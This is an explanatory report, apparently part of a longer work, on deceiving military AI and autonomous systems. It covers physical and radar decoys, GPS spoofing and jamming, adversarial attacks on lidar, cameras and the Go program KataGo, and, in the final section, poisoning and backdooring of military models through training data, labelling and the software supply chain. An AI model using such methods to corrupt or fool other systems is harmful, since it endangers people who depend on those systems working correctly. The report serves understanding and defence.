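Every piece of military hardware has several signatures, and a decoy has to copy only the ones the enemy can measure. Shape is the cheapest to copy. From a few kilometres away, plywood, an inflated skin or paint on tarmac can give the right outline. The Bulgarian site Actualno, translating an article from The Telegraph, reports that Ukraine has used inflatables, wooden rocket launchers and mock aircraft, and that satellite pictures from 2023 show a Tu-95MS bomber painted on the ground at a Russian air base.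 A painted bomber casts no shadow, so the painters have to add one, and it matches the sun for only part of the day.

Imitating a vehicle's heat takes more work. A vehicle that has been driving is hottest around its engine and exhaust, and its wheels or tracks are warmer than its hull. A decoy needs heat sources in the same places and enough fuel or battery power to keep them going. Wood and rubber return weak radar echoes, so builders add metal or the corner reflectors described earlier. They can make a decoy bright enough on radar fairly easily, but have much more trouble matching the pattern of bright points that a classifier has learned from real vehicles.

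A decoy transmitter imitating a headquarters or an air-defence battery has to send the right kind of signals at believable times. Sound can also suggest that troops are present. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes how, before a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices.

Movement and activity are the hardest to copy because they usually take people. A real launcher drives away after firing and leaves ruts, and fuel and ammunition trucks visit it. Sometimes the best decoy is a real unit whose apparent purpose is false. Ryan and Singer write that before its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region, Ukraine sent a large force to neighbouring Sumy, ostensibly to defend it. Russian sensors could have measured every signature of that force correctly without revealing its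 purpose.

### How a small missile imitates a fighter

The ADM-160 Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD) is a small jet-powered missile, made by the US company Raytheon, that carries electronics instead of a warhead. It receives an enemy radar's pulses and sends back altered copies that look like echoes from a much larger aircraft. BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* uses a Boeing patent to explain the principle, because the design of MALD's electronics is secret.

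The decoy first has to look as long as a real aircraft on radar. A radar pulse reaches the nose of an approaching aircraft before the tail, which spreads out the echo. If the aircraft is 15 metres long, the echo from the tail travels 30 metres farther and returns a ten-millionth of a second later. The decoy splits the pulse and delays some of the copies to produce the same spread.

The decoy also imitates the rhythm that a particular jet engine adds to a radar echo. The spinning blades at the front of the engine chop the echo at a regular rate, which a radar can use to tell one type of engine from another. A hypothetical engine with 30 blades turning 100 times a second would chop the echo 3,000 times a second.

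The decoy varies its signal to mimic a real aircraft's changing echo, because a perfectly steady one would look artificial. As a real aircraft turns slightly, different parts of it reflect most strongly, so the echo's strength and polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates) keep changing, and the aircraft's apparent centre shifts. The decoy doesn't have to fake movement, because it flies under its own power.

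This deception works only against radar. A camera close enough for a clear image would show a small missile. But the decoy can be especially misleading when it flies ahead of stealth aircraft such as the F-35, because the radar then shows the decoy as a convincing fighter and the real aircraft as only a faint trace.

*ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage found in September as the clearest evidence yet that US forces are using ADM-160 decoys over Iran. It links the wreckage to efforts to monitor Iran's air defences. The link is plausible because a radar that switches on to track a decoy reveals its position. The wreckage doesn't show whether the decoy fooled Iranian crews. If they shot it down, it worked, but it may simply have run out of fuel.

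### Wooden launchers in Ukraine

In the best-known success, reported by The Washington Post in August 2022, Ukraine built wooden copies of US-supplied rocket launchers such as HIMARS. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles at the decoys within a few weeks. Ukraine then expanded production.

The number comes from an anonymous senior Ukrainian official, who had reasons to publicise the trick. The story made Ukraine look clever and could make Russian crews hesitate before firing at a real launcher. The Post did review photographs of the replicas. A US diplomat also said Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the 16 the United States had sent by then. That fits the official's account, but Russia also exaggerates its successes when no decoys are involved.

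Even if the official's count is right, ten missiles aren't enough to judge how convincing the decoys were. We would also need to know how many decoys the Russians spotted by drone but ignored, and how often they spotted real launchers. The Post describes what the drones' cameras showed and doesn't mention recognition software, so this is evidence about whether decoys fool people. It's also unclear whether software was fooled when a Russian Lancet attack drone hit a mock Leopard 2A6 tank in the Sumy region. Новини Донбасу's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті* reports the strike but doesn't say whether an operator or software chose the target.

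### Decoy drones among armed ones

Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale in the air. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* (2024) describes a plan from late 2022 to send unarmed drones, some stuffed with rags or foam, alongside armed Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia now builds itself. Some decoys carry a silver-painted foam ball to make them look larger on radar. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, told AP that his side sees only a point with a speed, direction and altitude. Ukraine therefore has to jam or shoot at everything.

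Estimates of the decoys' share vary:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Share of decoys |
|---|---|---|
| A person familiar with Russian drone production, and a Ukrainian electronics expert | Drones launched at Ukraine, late 2024 | More than half |
| The same person familiar with production | Output of one factory, late 2024 | About 40 of 50 a day |
| Ukrainian Air Force | Drones launched at Ukraine, around autumn 2025 | About 40% |

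The last figure comes from Ihnat, as reported in Censor.NET's *Enemy uses 60% Shaheds and 40% decoy drones in attacks*. He added that some decoy models can carry explosives. This makes the deception more robust, because a defender who recognises a decoy model still can't safely ignore it.

Counting decoys also makes interception rates look better than they are for armed drones. Associated Press calculated that fewer than 6 per cent of the drones launched since late July 2024 had hit a discernible target. If half were decoys and none of those hit anything, the rate for armed drones was up to 12 per cent. The Latvian site bb.lv, summarising the New York Times, reports that Ukraine shot down or jammed 88 per cent of the drones launched in 2025, down from 93 per cent in the same period of 2024. More of the drones in 2025 were foam and plywood decoys, but we can't attribute the whole drop to them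 because Russia was also launching nearly nine times as many drones, in waves and along more confusing routes.

Some decoys use electronics as well as shape. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025), relaying the Ukrainian outlet Texty, describes a wooden drone called Parody whose transmitter makes it look as large on radar as an Il-76 transport plane. Defenders are unlikely to expect a Russian transport plane over Kyiv, so the false echo is probably meant more to confuse the gunners' radar than to pass for a real plane. Texty says crews sometimes fire 30 to 40 programmable shells, at about $9,000 each, at a single drone without hitting it. Those shells cost $270,000 to $360,000 in total, while an armed Shahed costs an estimated $50,000.

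Some decoys also carry a camera that shows Russia where the defending guns and missiles are. But these tactics mainly burden radar operators and gunners, and the published figures provide little evidence about recognition software.

### Shots per real target

A decoy doesn't have to fool the enemy every time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army has 20 missile launchers and 60 decoys. The enemy's detector flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 70 per cent of the decoys:

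20 × 0.9 = 18 launchers

60 × 0.7 = 42 decoys

The detector reports 60 targets, of which 18 are real. If the enemy fires once at each and never misses, it uses about 3.3 shots (60 ÷ 18) for every launcher it destroys, compared with one shot if there were no decoys.

The decoys are even more effective against an enemy that is short of missiles. With only 20 missiles, it could destroy all 18 detected launchers if there were no decoys, but only about six if it had to choose at random among 60 reports.

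The enemy can respond with cheaper weapons or with a second look. Suppose a missile costs $2 million and an attack drone $50,000, and both always destroy what they are aimed at. Suppose also that a thermal camera confirms 90 per cent of the launchers the detector reported, but only 20 per cent of the decoys, or 70 per cent if the decoys contain heaters. These figures are invented too:

| Enemy's method | Objects attacked | Launchers destroyed | Shots per launcher | Cost per launcher |
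|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 60 | 18 | 3.3 | $6.7 million |
| Drones | 60 | 18 | 3.3 | $167,000 |
| Missiles after a thermal check, unheated decoys | 25 | 16 | 1.5 | $3.0 million |
| Missiles after a thermal check, heated decoys | 46 | 16 | 2.8 | $5.6 million |

An attacker with cheaper weapons wastes just as many shots on decoys but spends far less on them. The 42 shots at decoys cost $84 million with missiles and $2.1 million with drones. If each decoy costs $20,000, its owner loses $840,000 worth of decoys either way. The owner still comes out ahead against drones, but by much less.

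The thermal check saves more than half the missiles when the decoys are cold. It also rejects two real launchers, and others may drive away while the enemy is checking. The check helps much less against heated decoys, so copying a second signature can be worth the effort.

A large number of decoys can make up for their poor quality. If a military builds 120 crude decoys and a detector mistakes only 35 per cent of them for real targets, the detector still reports 42 false targets. But crude decoys are more likely than realistic ones to fail a second check.

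Ukraine has turned to interceptor drones, which Ryan and Singer count among the efforts to bring down drones more cheaply. Interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types in May 2026, according to Texty's figures in Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*. Russia then increased its launches of jet-powered drones from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began shooting down fewer drones. The Institute for the Study of War, cited by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, says the usual salvo was 600 to 1,000 drones early in the year and is now 150 to 300. The 133 drones launched on the night before 13 August still included two decoy models, the Parody and the Gerbera. None of these reports gives the decoys' share for 2026.

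### What gives a decoy away

A decoy fails when the enemy checks something its builders didn't copy. A launcher that is supposed to have just arrived should be warm and have left tracks. If it then stands in the same place for a week and no fuel truck visits, an analyst will start to doubt it.

Each of these clues is weak alone, because a real launcher in hiding may also be cold and motionless. If 90 per cent of decoys and 30 per cent of real launchers are cold, finding a cold object triples the odds that it is a decoy. Suppose missing tracks are equally strong evidence. The two clues together would then multiply the odds by nine if they were independent, but they usually aren't, because a launcher parked for days will be cold and its tracks will have faded.

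Ryan and Singer cite a maxim, named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones, that deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information. Its less familiar second half is that the deception becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more of those channels. A heated decoy with false radio traffic is therefore more dangerous than a bare one, because a commander who has checked three sensors will be more confident that the decoy is real.

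Decoys are particularly vulnerable to repeated imagery, as Colonel Turner's dummy airfields were. Almost anyone who can pay can now compare commercial satellite images of a site from different days. Decoys work best when the enemy has to decide quickly, as Russia did when it believed a HIMARS launcher might soon drive away.

Software that classifies one picture at a time can't detect that a launcher hasn't moved since last week. Developers can add a comparison with older pictures, which computers do faster than people, but the system then needs regular coverage of the same place. A classifier might also catch a decoy by accident, because models often learn from the ground around a vehicle. One trained on launchers with fresh ruts beside them might give a lower score to a decoy on untouched grass.

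### Launchers and painted aircraft in Iran

Although US forces used AI to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran, the public evidence doesn't show how well decoys worked against the software. Ynet, relaying a New York Times report from April, says the Pentagon had counted 11,000 targets struck. But US officials didn't know how many of the destroyed launcher sites were dummies, according to Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says*.

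That admission is more credible than a boast because it weakens the US government's own claims of success. But decoys are also a convenient excuse for a poor count. As in Kosovo, the attacker can't measure the decoys' effect without knowing what it hit. By May, US intelligence believed Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. Decoys may have helped, but Iran also hid launchers in caves and dug others out of damaged bunkers. It is unclear from these reports whether software, an analyst or both mistook a dummy for a launcher.

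*Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, claims that US strike footage shows attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys, and concludes that the United States had run out of useful targets. Press TV has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

The most famous Iranian decoy, a supposed painting of a helicopter, may have been a real helicopter. On 4 March, Israel's military published an infrared video of a strike on what it called an Mi-17, and viewers argued that the target was only a painting, as NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* reports. Sceptics quoted on NDTV's Hindi site replied that ordinary paint could hardly produce the heat signature and shadow in the video. Nobody has officially confirmed that it was a decoy, according to SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*. Islam's *Image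 claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* found that pictures of painted fighter jets that spread soon afterwards were fakes made with Google's AI tools. NDTV's Hindi site also repeats, without confirming it, a claim that Iran ordered more than 900,000 inflatable tanks and launchers from China.

### Mannequins beside the road

The decoys most clearly linked to AI appeared in November 2026. Russian troops began placing pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. The displays imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones and escort convoys. UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) adds that the trucks no longer run. UNN says there are no reliable data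 on whether the tactic works.

Even the mannequins' purpose is uncertain. UA.News says they are "presumably" meant to distract drones, particularly those with AI, and the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN, which relies on the monitoring channel Exilenova+, also calls this an assumption. Russia was using mannequins before self-targeting drones became a serious threat to its supply roads. In October 2024, The Telegraph reported on dummies that seemed meant to deceive human drone pilots, according to UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House said then that the dummies could make pilots doubt whether they were attacking the right target. The new mannequins might also deter Ukrainian pilots by persuading them that someone is guarding the road.

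Detection software may well mistake a mannequin for a soldier, because a detector trained to find people and trucks may have no category for dummies, and a uniformed figure behind a gun has roughly the right outline. A thermal camera should do better at night, because a mannequin has no body heat and a truck that doesn't run has a cold engine. But a Hornet drone that dives on a scrap pickup is lost even if its operator later recognises the mistake, and at a reported $6,000 it probably costs more than the decoys.

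A video of a Hornet hitting a mannequin wouldn't prove that the mannequin had fooled the software, because an operator may have chosen the target.

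## How can autonomous vehicles be misled in navigation and behaviour?

Decoys mislead a weapon about what is in front of it. An enemy can also mislead an autonomous vehicle about where it is, or learn how the vehicle reacts and provoke a reaction that helps the enemy. A satellite receiver isn't AI, but a drone without a pilot has to act on whatever position its receiver reports.

### How a false signal shifts a position

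GPS and other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) work by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, so a timing error of one microsecond changes that distance by about 300 metres. A receiver's cheap clock is often wrong by much more than a microsecond, so the receiver treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside latitude, longitude and height, and needs signals from at least four satellites.

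Delaying every satellite signal equally doesn't change the position a receiver calculates, because the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock. Suppose a truck is on an east–west road, with one satellite far to the west and another far to the east. If only the western signal arrives one microsecond late, the truck appears 150 metres too far east. If the eastern signal also arrives one microsecond early, the error grows to 300 metres. A spoofer, which replaces real signals with false ones, therefore has to imitate several satellites at once, with errors that are consistent with each other.

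Jamming is much easier, because satellite signals are very weak at the ground and a transmitter can drown them in noise. But a jammed receiver usually stops reporting a position, which warns the user. On 9 November 2026, probable jamming disrupted navigation on around fifty aircraft over the Netherlands for about twenty minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* gives a higher count for a wider area. Seven aircraft approaching Schiphol reported problems, and all landed safely by other means. Analysts traced the signal to the North Sea, where Russian-flagged ships were sailing, but nobody has established who sent it.

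A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position, so the user may not notice the problem. Spoofing in civil aviation rose by an estimated 500 per cent between January and August 2024, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (cited in Gaur, *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*). False ship positions can also corrupt the information intelligence analysts use.

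### Capturing a drone

The clearest public demonstration took place in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the engineer Todd Humphreys and his students spoofed their own civilian drone, a Hornet Mini (unrelated to the Hornets in Ukraine). *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how the drone was hovering about 18 metres up when false signals from a hilltop 620 metres away made it appear to climb. Its autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot stood by to prevent a crash.

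The drone also measured height with an altimeter, and its software ignored the GPS height. But the software still used GPS vertical speed to predict the next height, so false GPS data could still distort its height estimate. Adding a sensor protects a vehicle only if the software can work without the compromised one.

Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer it, because the spoofer's operator had to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot would respond. The researchers could do both because the drone was theirs and was hovering at a known spot.

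The test drew interest partly because Iran had captured a CIA surveillance drone, the RQ-170, almost intact in December 2011. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's control link, which made it head home on autopilot, and then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues call these claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts conjectured that Iran jammed those signals and that the drone fell back on civilian GPS. As of 2012, neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained the capture, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*. A malfunction could also have brought the drone down. The White Sands test showed only that it was possible to spoof a civilian drone.

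### Shells and missiles in Ukraine

The Excalibur, a US-made, GPS-guided artillery shell, lost most of its accuracy in Ukraine as Russia adapted its electronic warfare. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress that the shell's success rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). The Sun Journal, reprinting The Washington Post, cites confidential Ukrainian assessments that the rate fell below 10 per cent over several months. The Japan Times (2024) reports that, according to two artillery commanders, Ukraine then stopped using the shells.

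These accounts agree on the size of the fall but not on its speed. They also don't show that Russia deceived the shells. The Kyiv Post explains that Excalibur steers with inertial sensors and uses GPS to correct them, and that either jamming or spoofing could interrupt the corrections.

Ukraine's Lima system uses spoofing to make receivers around Kyiv show their location as Lima, Peru. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Unit "Lima" Jams GPS Signals*, its developers began with jamming, later added false coordinates, and deployed an improved version in August 2025. They say it diverted more than 10,000 drones and 30 cruise missiles in the first three months of 2026. A commander also claims that 33 of 62 Kinzhal ballistic missiles broke apart after entering its coverage. The New York Times visited the operators but couldn't confirm any of these figures, according to TechRadar's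 *No bullets, no interceptors*.

Officers say the missiles break up because a false position makes them turn too sharply for their speed. That is physically plausible, but missiles also fail on their own. Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, notes that the two causes can be hard to tell apart and that Ukraine won't say how often each occurs. To judge the figure of 33 out of 62, we would need to know how often Kinzhals break up where Lima isn't operating.

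Russia's spending on antennas that resist jamming is better evidence that satellite interference works, since an army would be unlikely to buy so many if the interference were harmless. The Lima team found these antennas on Russian weapons at the end of 2024. Russia has since enlarged them from four elements to eight, then 16 and now 32, each time after a Lima update, according to Mint. It has ordered more than 100,000 of the 32-element units for 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in Dagens PS's *32 antenner gör Putins mördarrobotar omöjliga att störa ut*.

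Russia also uses spoofing, and its transmitters in Kaliningrad have affected the routes of Ukrainian attack drones, according to Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026). Spoofing can hurt the side that uses it. Mint reports that Lima sometimes interferes with Ukraine's own drones, and that electronic interference can send a weapon into a civilian area.

### Navigating without trusted satellites

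The larger antennas compare the signal at each element, and software combines the signals so that those from a jammer's direction cancel out while those from the satellites remain. In theory, an antenna with four elements can suppress three jammers in different directions, and one with 32 can suppress 31. The defender can respond with more transmitters, but they must be spread out around the drone's path, which requires money and land.

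Authenticated signals carry a digital signature that shows they came from the real satellite system. Military GPS uses encryption for this purpose, and Europe's Galileo system began offering authentication to civilian users in 2025. A signature doesn't prevent jamming, and it doesn't fully prevent spoofing, because an enemy can rebroadcast a genuine signal slightly late, which changes the measured distance while the signature stays valid. If a vehicle switches to unsigned signals whenever the signed ones disappear, as some experts think the RQ-170 did, an enemy can jam the signed signals and then spoof the unsigned ones.

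Inertial sensors need no outside signal. They measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation, and software adds these up to calculate how far it has moved. The trouble is that small errors accumulate:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

If the software's estimate of which way is down is wrong by 0.06 degrees, it counts a small part of gravity as a sideways acceleration of about 0.01 metres per second squared. The resulting position error is 18 metres after one minute, enough for a shell to miss a gun, and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Better sensors drift more slowly but cost more.

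A spoofer can also exploit inertial drift. Navigation software can compare GNSS with its inertial sensors and reject a GNSS position that suddenly jumps by five kilometres. But if the false position moves away from the true one slowly enough, the software may treat the difference as ordinary drift and correct its inertial estimate to match the false position.

Russia's newer Geran attack drones correct drift by comparing images from an onboard camera with stored pictures of the terrain along their route, according to UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems*. Jamming can't directly affect this. But the method is less accurate than satellite navigation and depends on light, season and the length of shadows, according to UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous*.

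Featureless terrain is another weakness, because drift builds up while there are no landmarks to correct it. *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) puts the cruising speed of the latest Geran-5 at roughly 450 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a drone crossing water for ten minutes would cover 75 kilometres without a landmark. With the drift in the example above, it could reach the coast 1.8 kilometres to either side of its planned route, so the software would have to search a strip of stored pictures 3.6 kilometres wide. It could find its position from a distinctive harbour, but a long beach or a snow-covered plain would match the camera image about equally well in many places, and the software might choose the wrong one.

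Defenders can also change how the ground looks. An adviser to Ukraine's president has warned that the country may have to switch off lights at night, starting with roads and highways, if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*). Darkness would hide landmarks from the drones but make the roads more dangerous for Ukrainians. Steering a drone to a wrong place that the defenders choose would be much harder. A false pattern of lights, like those the British laid out in fields during the Second World War, would have to match the stored pictures better than the real roads do, and be close enough to the drone's inertial estimate of its position for the software to accept it.

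Russia can reduce these problems by photographing the same ground at different times of day. In UNN's *Insensitive to electronic warfare, but dependent on databases*, the adviser says Russian reconnaissance drones already photograph Ukraine daily. An aviation expert in the same article says a navigation module costs several thousand dollars, and usually no more than $10,000 to $20,000. Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which would need its own survey.

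Defending against one kind of drone guidance can also make another kind more dangerous to civilians. On 2 December 2026, Russian drones killed at least nine people in and around Kyiv. The same adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, said that Ukraine had blocked GPS- and radio-guided drones there, so Russia was now hitting the city "practically 'at random'" with drones that guide themselves (UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*). He gave this explanation on the day of the attack, and confirming it would require examining the wreckage.

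### Phantom obstacles

Even when a vehicle's position estimate is correct, an attacker can cause errors in how it detects its surroundings. Most published attacks of this kind target driverless cars, many of which use lidar to measure distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. An attacker can imitate a reflection by firing a laser at the sensor. If the false pulse arrives a tenth of a microsecond after the sensor emits its own, the lidar records a point 15 metres away. Enough of these points can look like an obstacle.

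In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues reported that false lidar points made the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu detect a non-existent obstacle about 75 per cent of the time. In simulation, the false obstacle made a car brake hard or remain stopped at a green light. Takami Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars in 2024 and found that newer models, some of which vary the timing of their pulses, were harder to fool with false objects. Some of the newer models were still vulnerable to a different attack, which hides real objects by overwhelming the sensor with pulses.

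Cameras have similar weaknesses. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier misread it in 85 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla using driver assistance slowed down for it.

Military vehicles driving cross-country don't depend on stop signs, so the sticker attack has little military use. Phantom obstacles are more relevant, since an unmanned supply truck also has to avoid hitting things. But creating them with a laser means keeping it pointed at a small moving sensor, and a soldier close enough to do that could usually block the road instead.

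### Provoking a known response

The phantom obstacle works because the attacker knows the car will brake. An opponent can exploit any dependable rule in the same way. If unmanned trucks always stop for people, one person standing in the road can halt a convoy. If a drone always flies home when it loses its control link, jamming the link sends it along a route the enemy can predict. The Iranian account of the RQ-170, whether or not it is true, relies on this behaviour.

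An opponent may not need to know the rules, because software can discover them by trial and error. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available system for the board game Go. The program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It couldn't read KataGo's weights, but it could check which move KataGo would favour in any position. A strategy designed in this way to make one particular opponent play badly is called an adversarial policy.

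The first version of the attacking program tricked KataGo into ending games too early. The researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained the program again, and the new version exploited a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs easily beat the attacking program, because it plays poorly against anyone who doesn't share KataGo's flaw. Human experts later learned the trick and used it without a computer.

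Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by retraining the attacker against each one:

| Defence | Retrained attacker's win rate | Win rate when the defender examined about 65,000 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice on ring positions | 92% | 56%, with a different attacker and a newer KataGo |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 90% | 42% |
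| A different type of network | 78% | 78% |

The first defence stopped the original attacker completely, but a slightly different ring worked after retraining that used only 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence. Another new attacker beat the second defence in 81 per cent of games with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, but its win rate fell to 4 per cent when the defender searched more. So the defences worked well against any attack that stayed the same, and they made attacks harder and sometimes much less reliable.

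Other research suggests that this problem extends beyond Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks by extra players in simulated environments, including the video game StarCraft II. When the researchers retrained the victims in one environment, the training never settled and the victims got worse at their normal task. Finding weaknesses may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method that searches for situations in which a program plays badly, without first training an opponent.

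Tseng and colleagues chose Go as a favourable case for the defender, because the rules are fixed, each side has few legal moves and the program, KataGo, is far stronger than any human. A military system faces a much wider range of tricks. But the attackers could practise against KataGo as often as they liked, whereas an army rarely has a working copy of the enemy's software unless it captures one.

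### Marines in a cardboard box

Eight US Marines found weaknesses in a robot that DARPA was developing to detect people, in about a day and without any computation. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers had spent six days improving the robot with the Marines' help, according to Business Insider. The Marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind branches from a fir tree.

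HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that Scharre heard from a source named Phil that the Marines had defeated the system. This is an anecdote about an early prototype, with no count of failed attempts, but the explanation is convincing. The software had learned to detect people walking, and after six days the Marines knew this. They used somersaults and boxes to deliberately create a distribution shift, presenting the software with inputs unlike those it had learned from.

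A human guard would have noticed giggling coming from a box. The developers could have made the robot report anything that moved towards it, but then the Marines could have rolled empty boxes at it until its operators stopped responding to the reports.

### Does random behaviour help?

Randomness helps when the enemy has to guess a choice in advance. Suppose an unmanned truck can take a northern or a southern road, and the enemy can ambush only one of them. An ambush destroys the truck 80 per cent of the time in the north and 40 per cent in the south. If the truck always goes south, an enemy who has learned this destroys it on 40 per cent of trips. If it goes north one time in three, at random, the loss rate is

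ambush in the north: ⅓ × 80% = 27%

ambush in the south: ⅔ × 40% = 27%

Even an enemy who knows the odds of the truck taking each route can't destroy it more than 27 per cent of the time. Choosing the route by tossing a coin would be worse, because the enemy would wait in the north and destroy the truck 40 per cent of the time. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training methods which look for this kind of balance might make Go programs harder to exploit.

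But making a system's choices random doesn't correct its errors of judgement or recognition. If KataGo misjudges every ring of stones, it will still misjudge them when it picks at random among the moves it rates highly. The Marines' robot could have patrolled at random and still failed to recognise a person in a box.

Randomness also makes it harder for vehicles to work together. If ten drones each choose one of ten areas to search, independently and at random, they will cover about 6.5 areas on average. They can avoid this by sharing a random plan before launch, but then an enemy who captures one drone may be able to read the whole plan.

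Unpredictable behaviour also weakens human control. A commander who approves a mission needs to know roughly what the vehicles will do, and a vehicle that sometimes does something else is harder to supervise and to keep away from friendly troops. It also takes longer to test. If a dangerous action occurs at random once in 1,000 missions, testers need about 3,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

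An army can limit these drawbacks by randomising only choices where every option is acceptable, such as routes, departure times and search patterns. It can't reasonably randomise whether a truck stops for a person in the road, so anyone willing to stand there can still stop the convoy.

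## How can an enemy corrupt or steal a military model?

Paint, decoys and false signals work without changing the model. An enemy can also corrupt the model while developers are building it, or get hold of a copy and search it for weaknesses.

### Who can tamper with a model

Many people outside an army handle the material that goes into its models:

| Stage | Who could tamper | What they could change |
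|---|---|---|
| Collecting public images | Anyone who controls a website that developers download from | The pictures, but usually not their captions |
| Collecting battlefield footage | The enemy in front of the camera | The scene |
| Labelling | A contractor's employee | The labels |
| Choosing a pretrained model | Its publisher, or someone imitating the publisher | The model's weights or design |
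| Training and packaging | A developer, or the author of a software library | Almost anything |
| Updating | An intruder on the server that stores the models | The whole model |

Public images matter even to an army with secret data, because developers often adapt a model that someone else has already trained. Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on open-source computer-vision models to save time and money, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A fault planted in such a model can survive the adaptation. BadNets, an early study of image classifiers, demonstrated this, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up a research programme of the US intelligence agencies.

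Attackers can also tamper with the software used to build models, which is a more familiar crime. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's preview version on Linux received the malicious package, which stole files but did not tamper with models. Reese and colleagues write that security researchers have also gained unauthorised access to private models on the hosting platform Hugging Face, and an intruder with that kind of access might be able to alter a model. Employees can do damage without breaking in. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of its models.

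An enemy without computer skills can corrupt a model's training data by staging what drones film on the battlefield. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Ukraine has millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, already uses them to train the target detection in its Delta battle-management network, and is now letting allies train models on them. Russia decides what stands beside the roads in many of those frames. If annotators label a scrap truck with mannequins as a mobile gun team, the next model will learn to attack scrap trucks. If Ukraine retrains its drones to recognise striped trucks, Russia can paint stripes on wrecks to draw attacks.

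But the Russians can't see which frames the developers use or how they label them. If annotators recognise the decoys and label them as decoys, the staged footage improves the model. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that its mid-range drones can already tell decoys from real Russian equipment.

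### Wrong labels, right labels and hidden triggers

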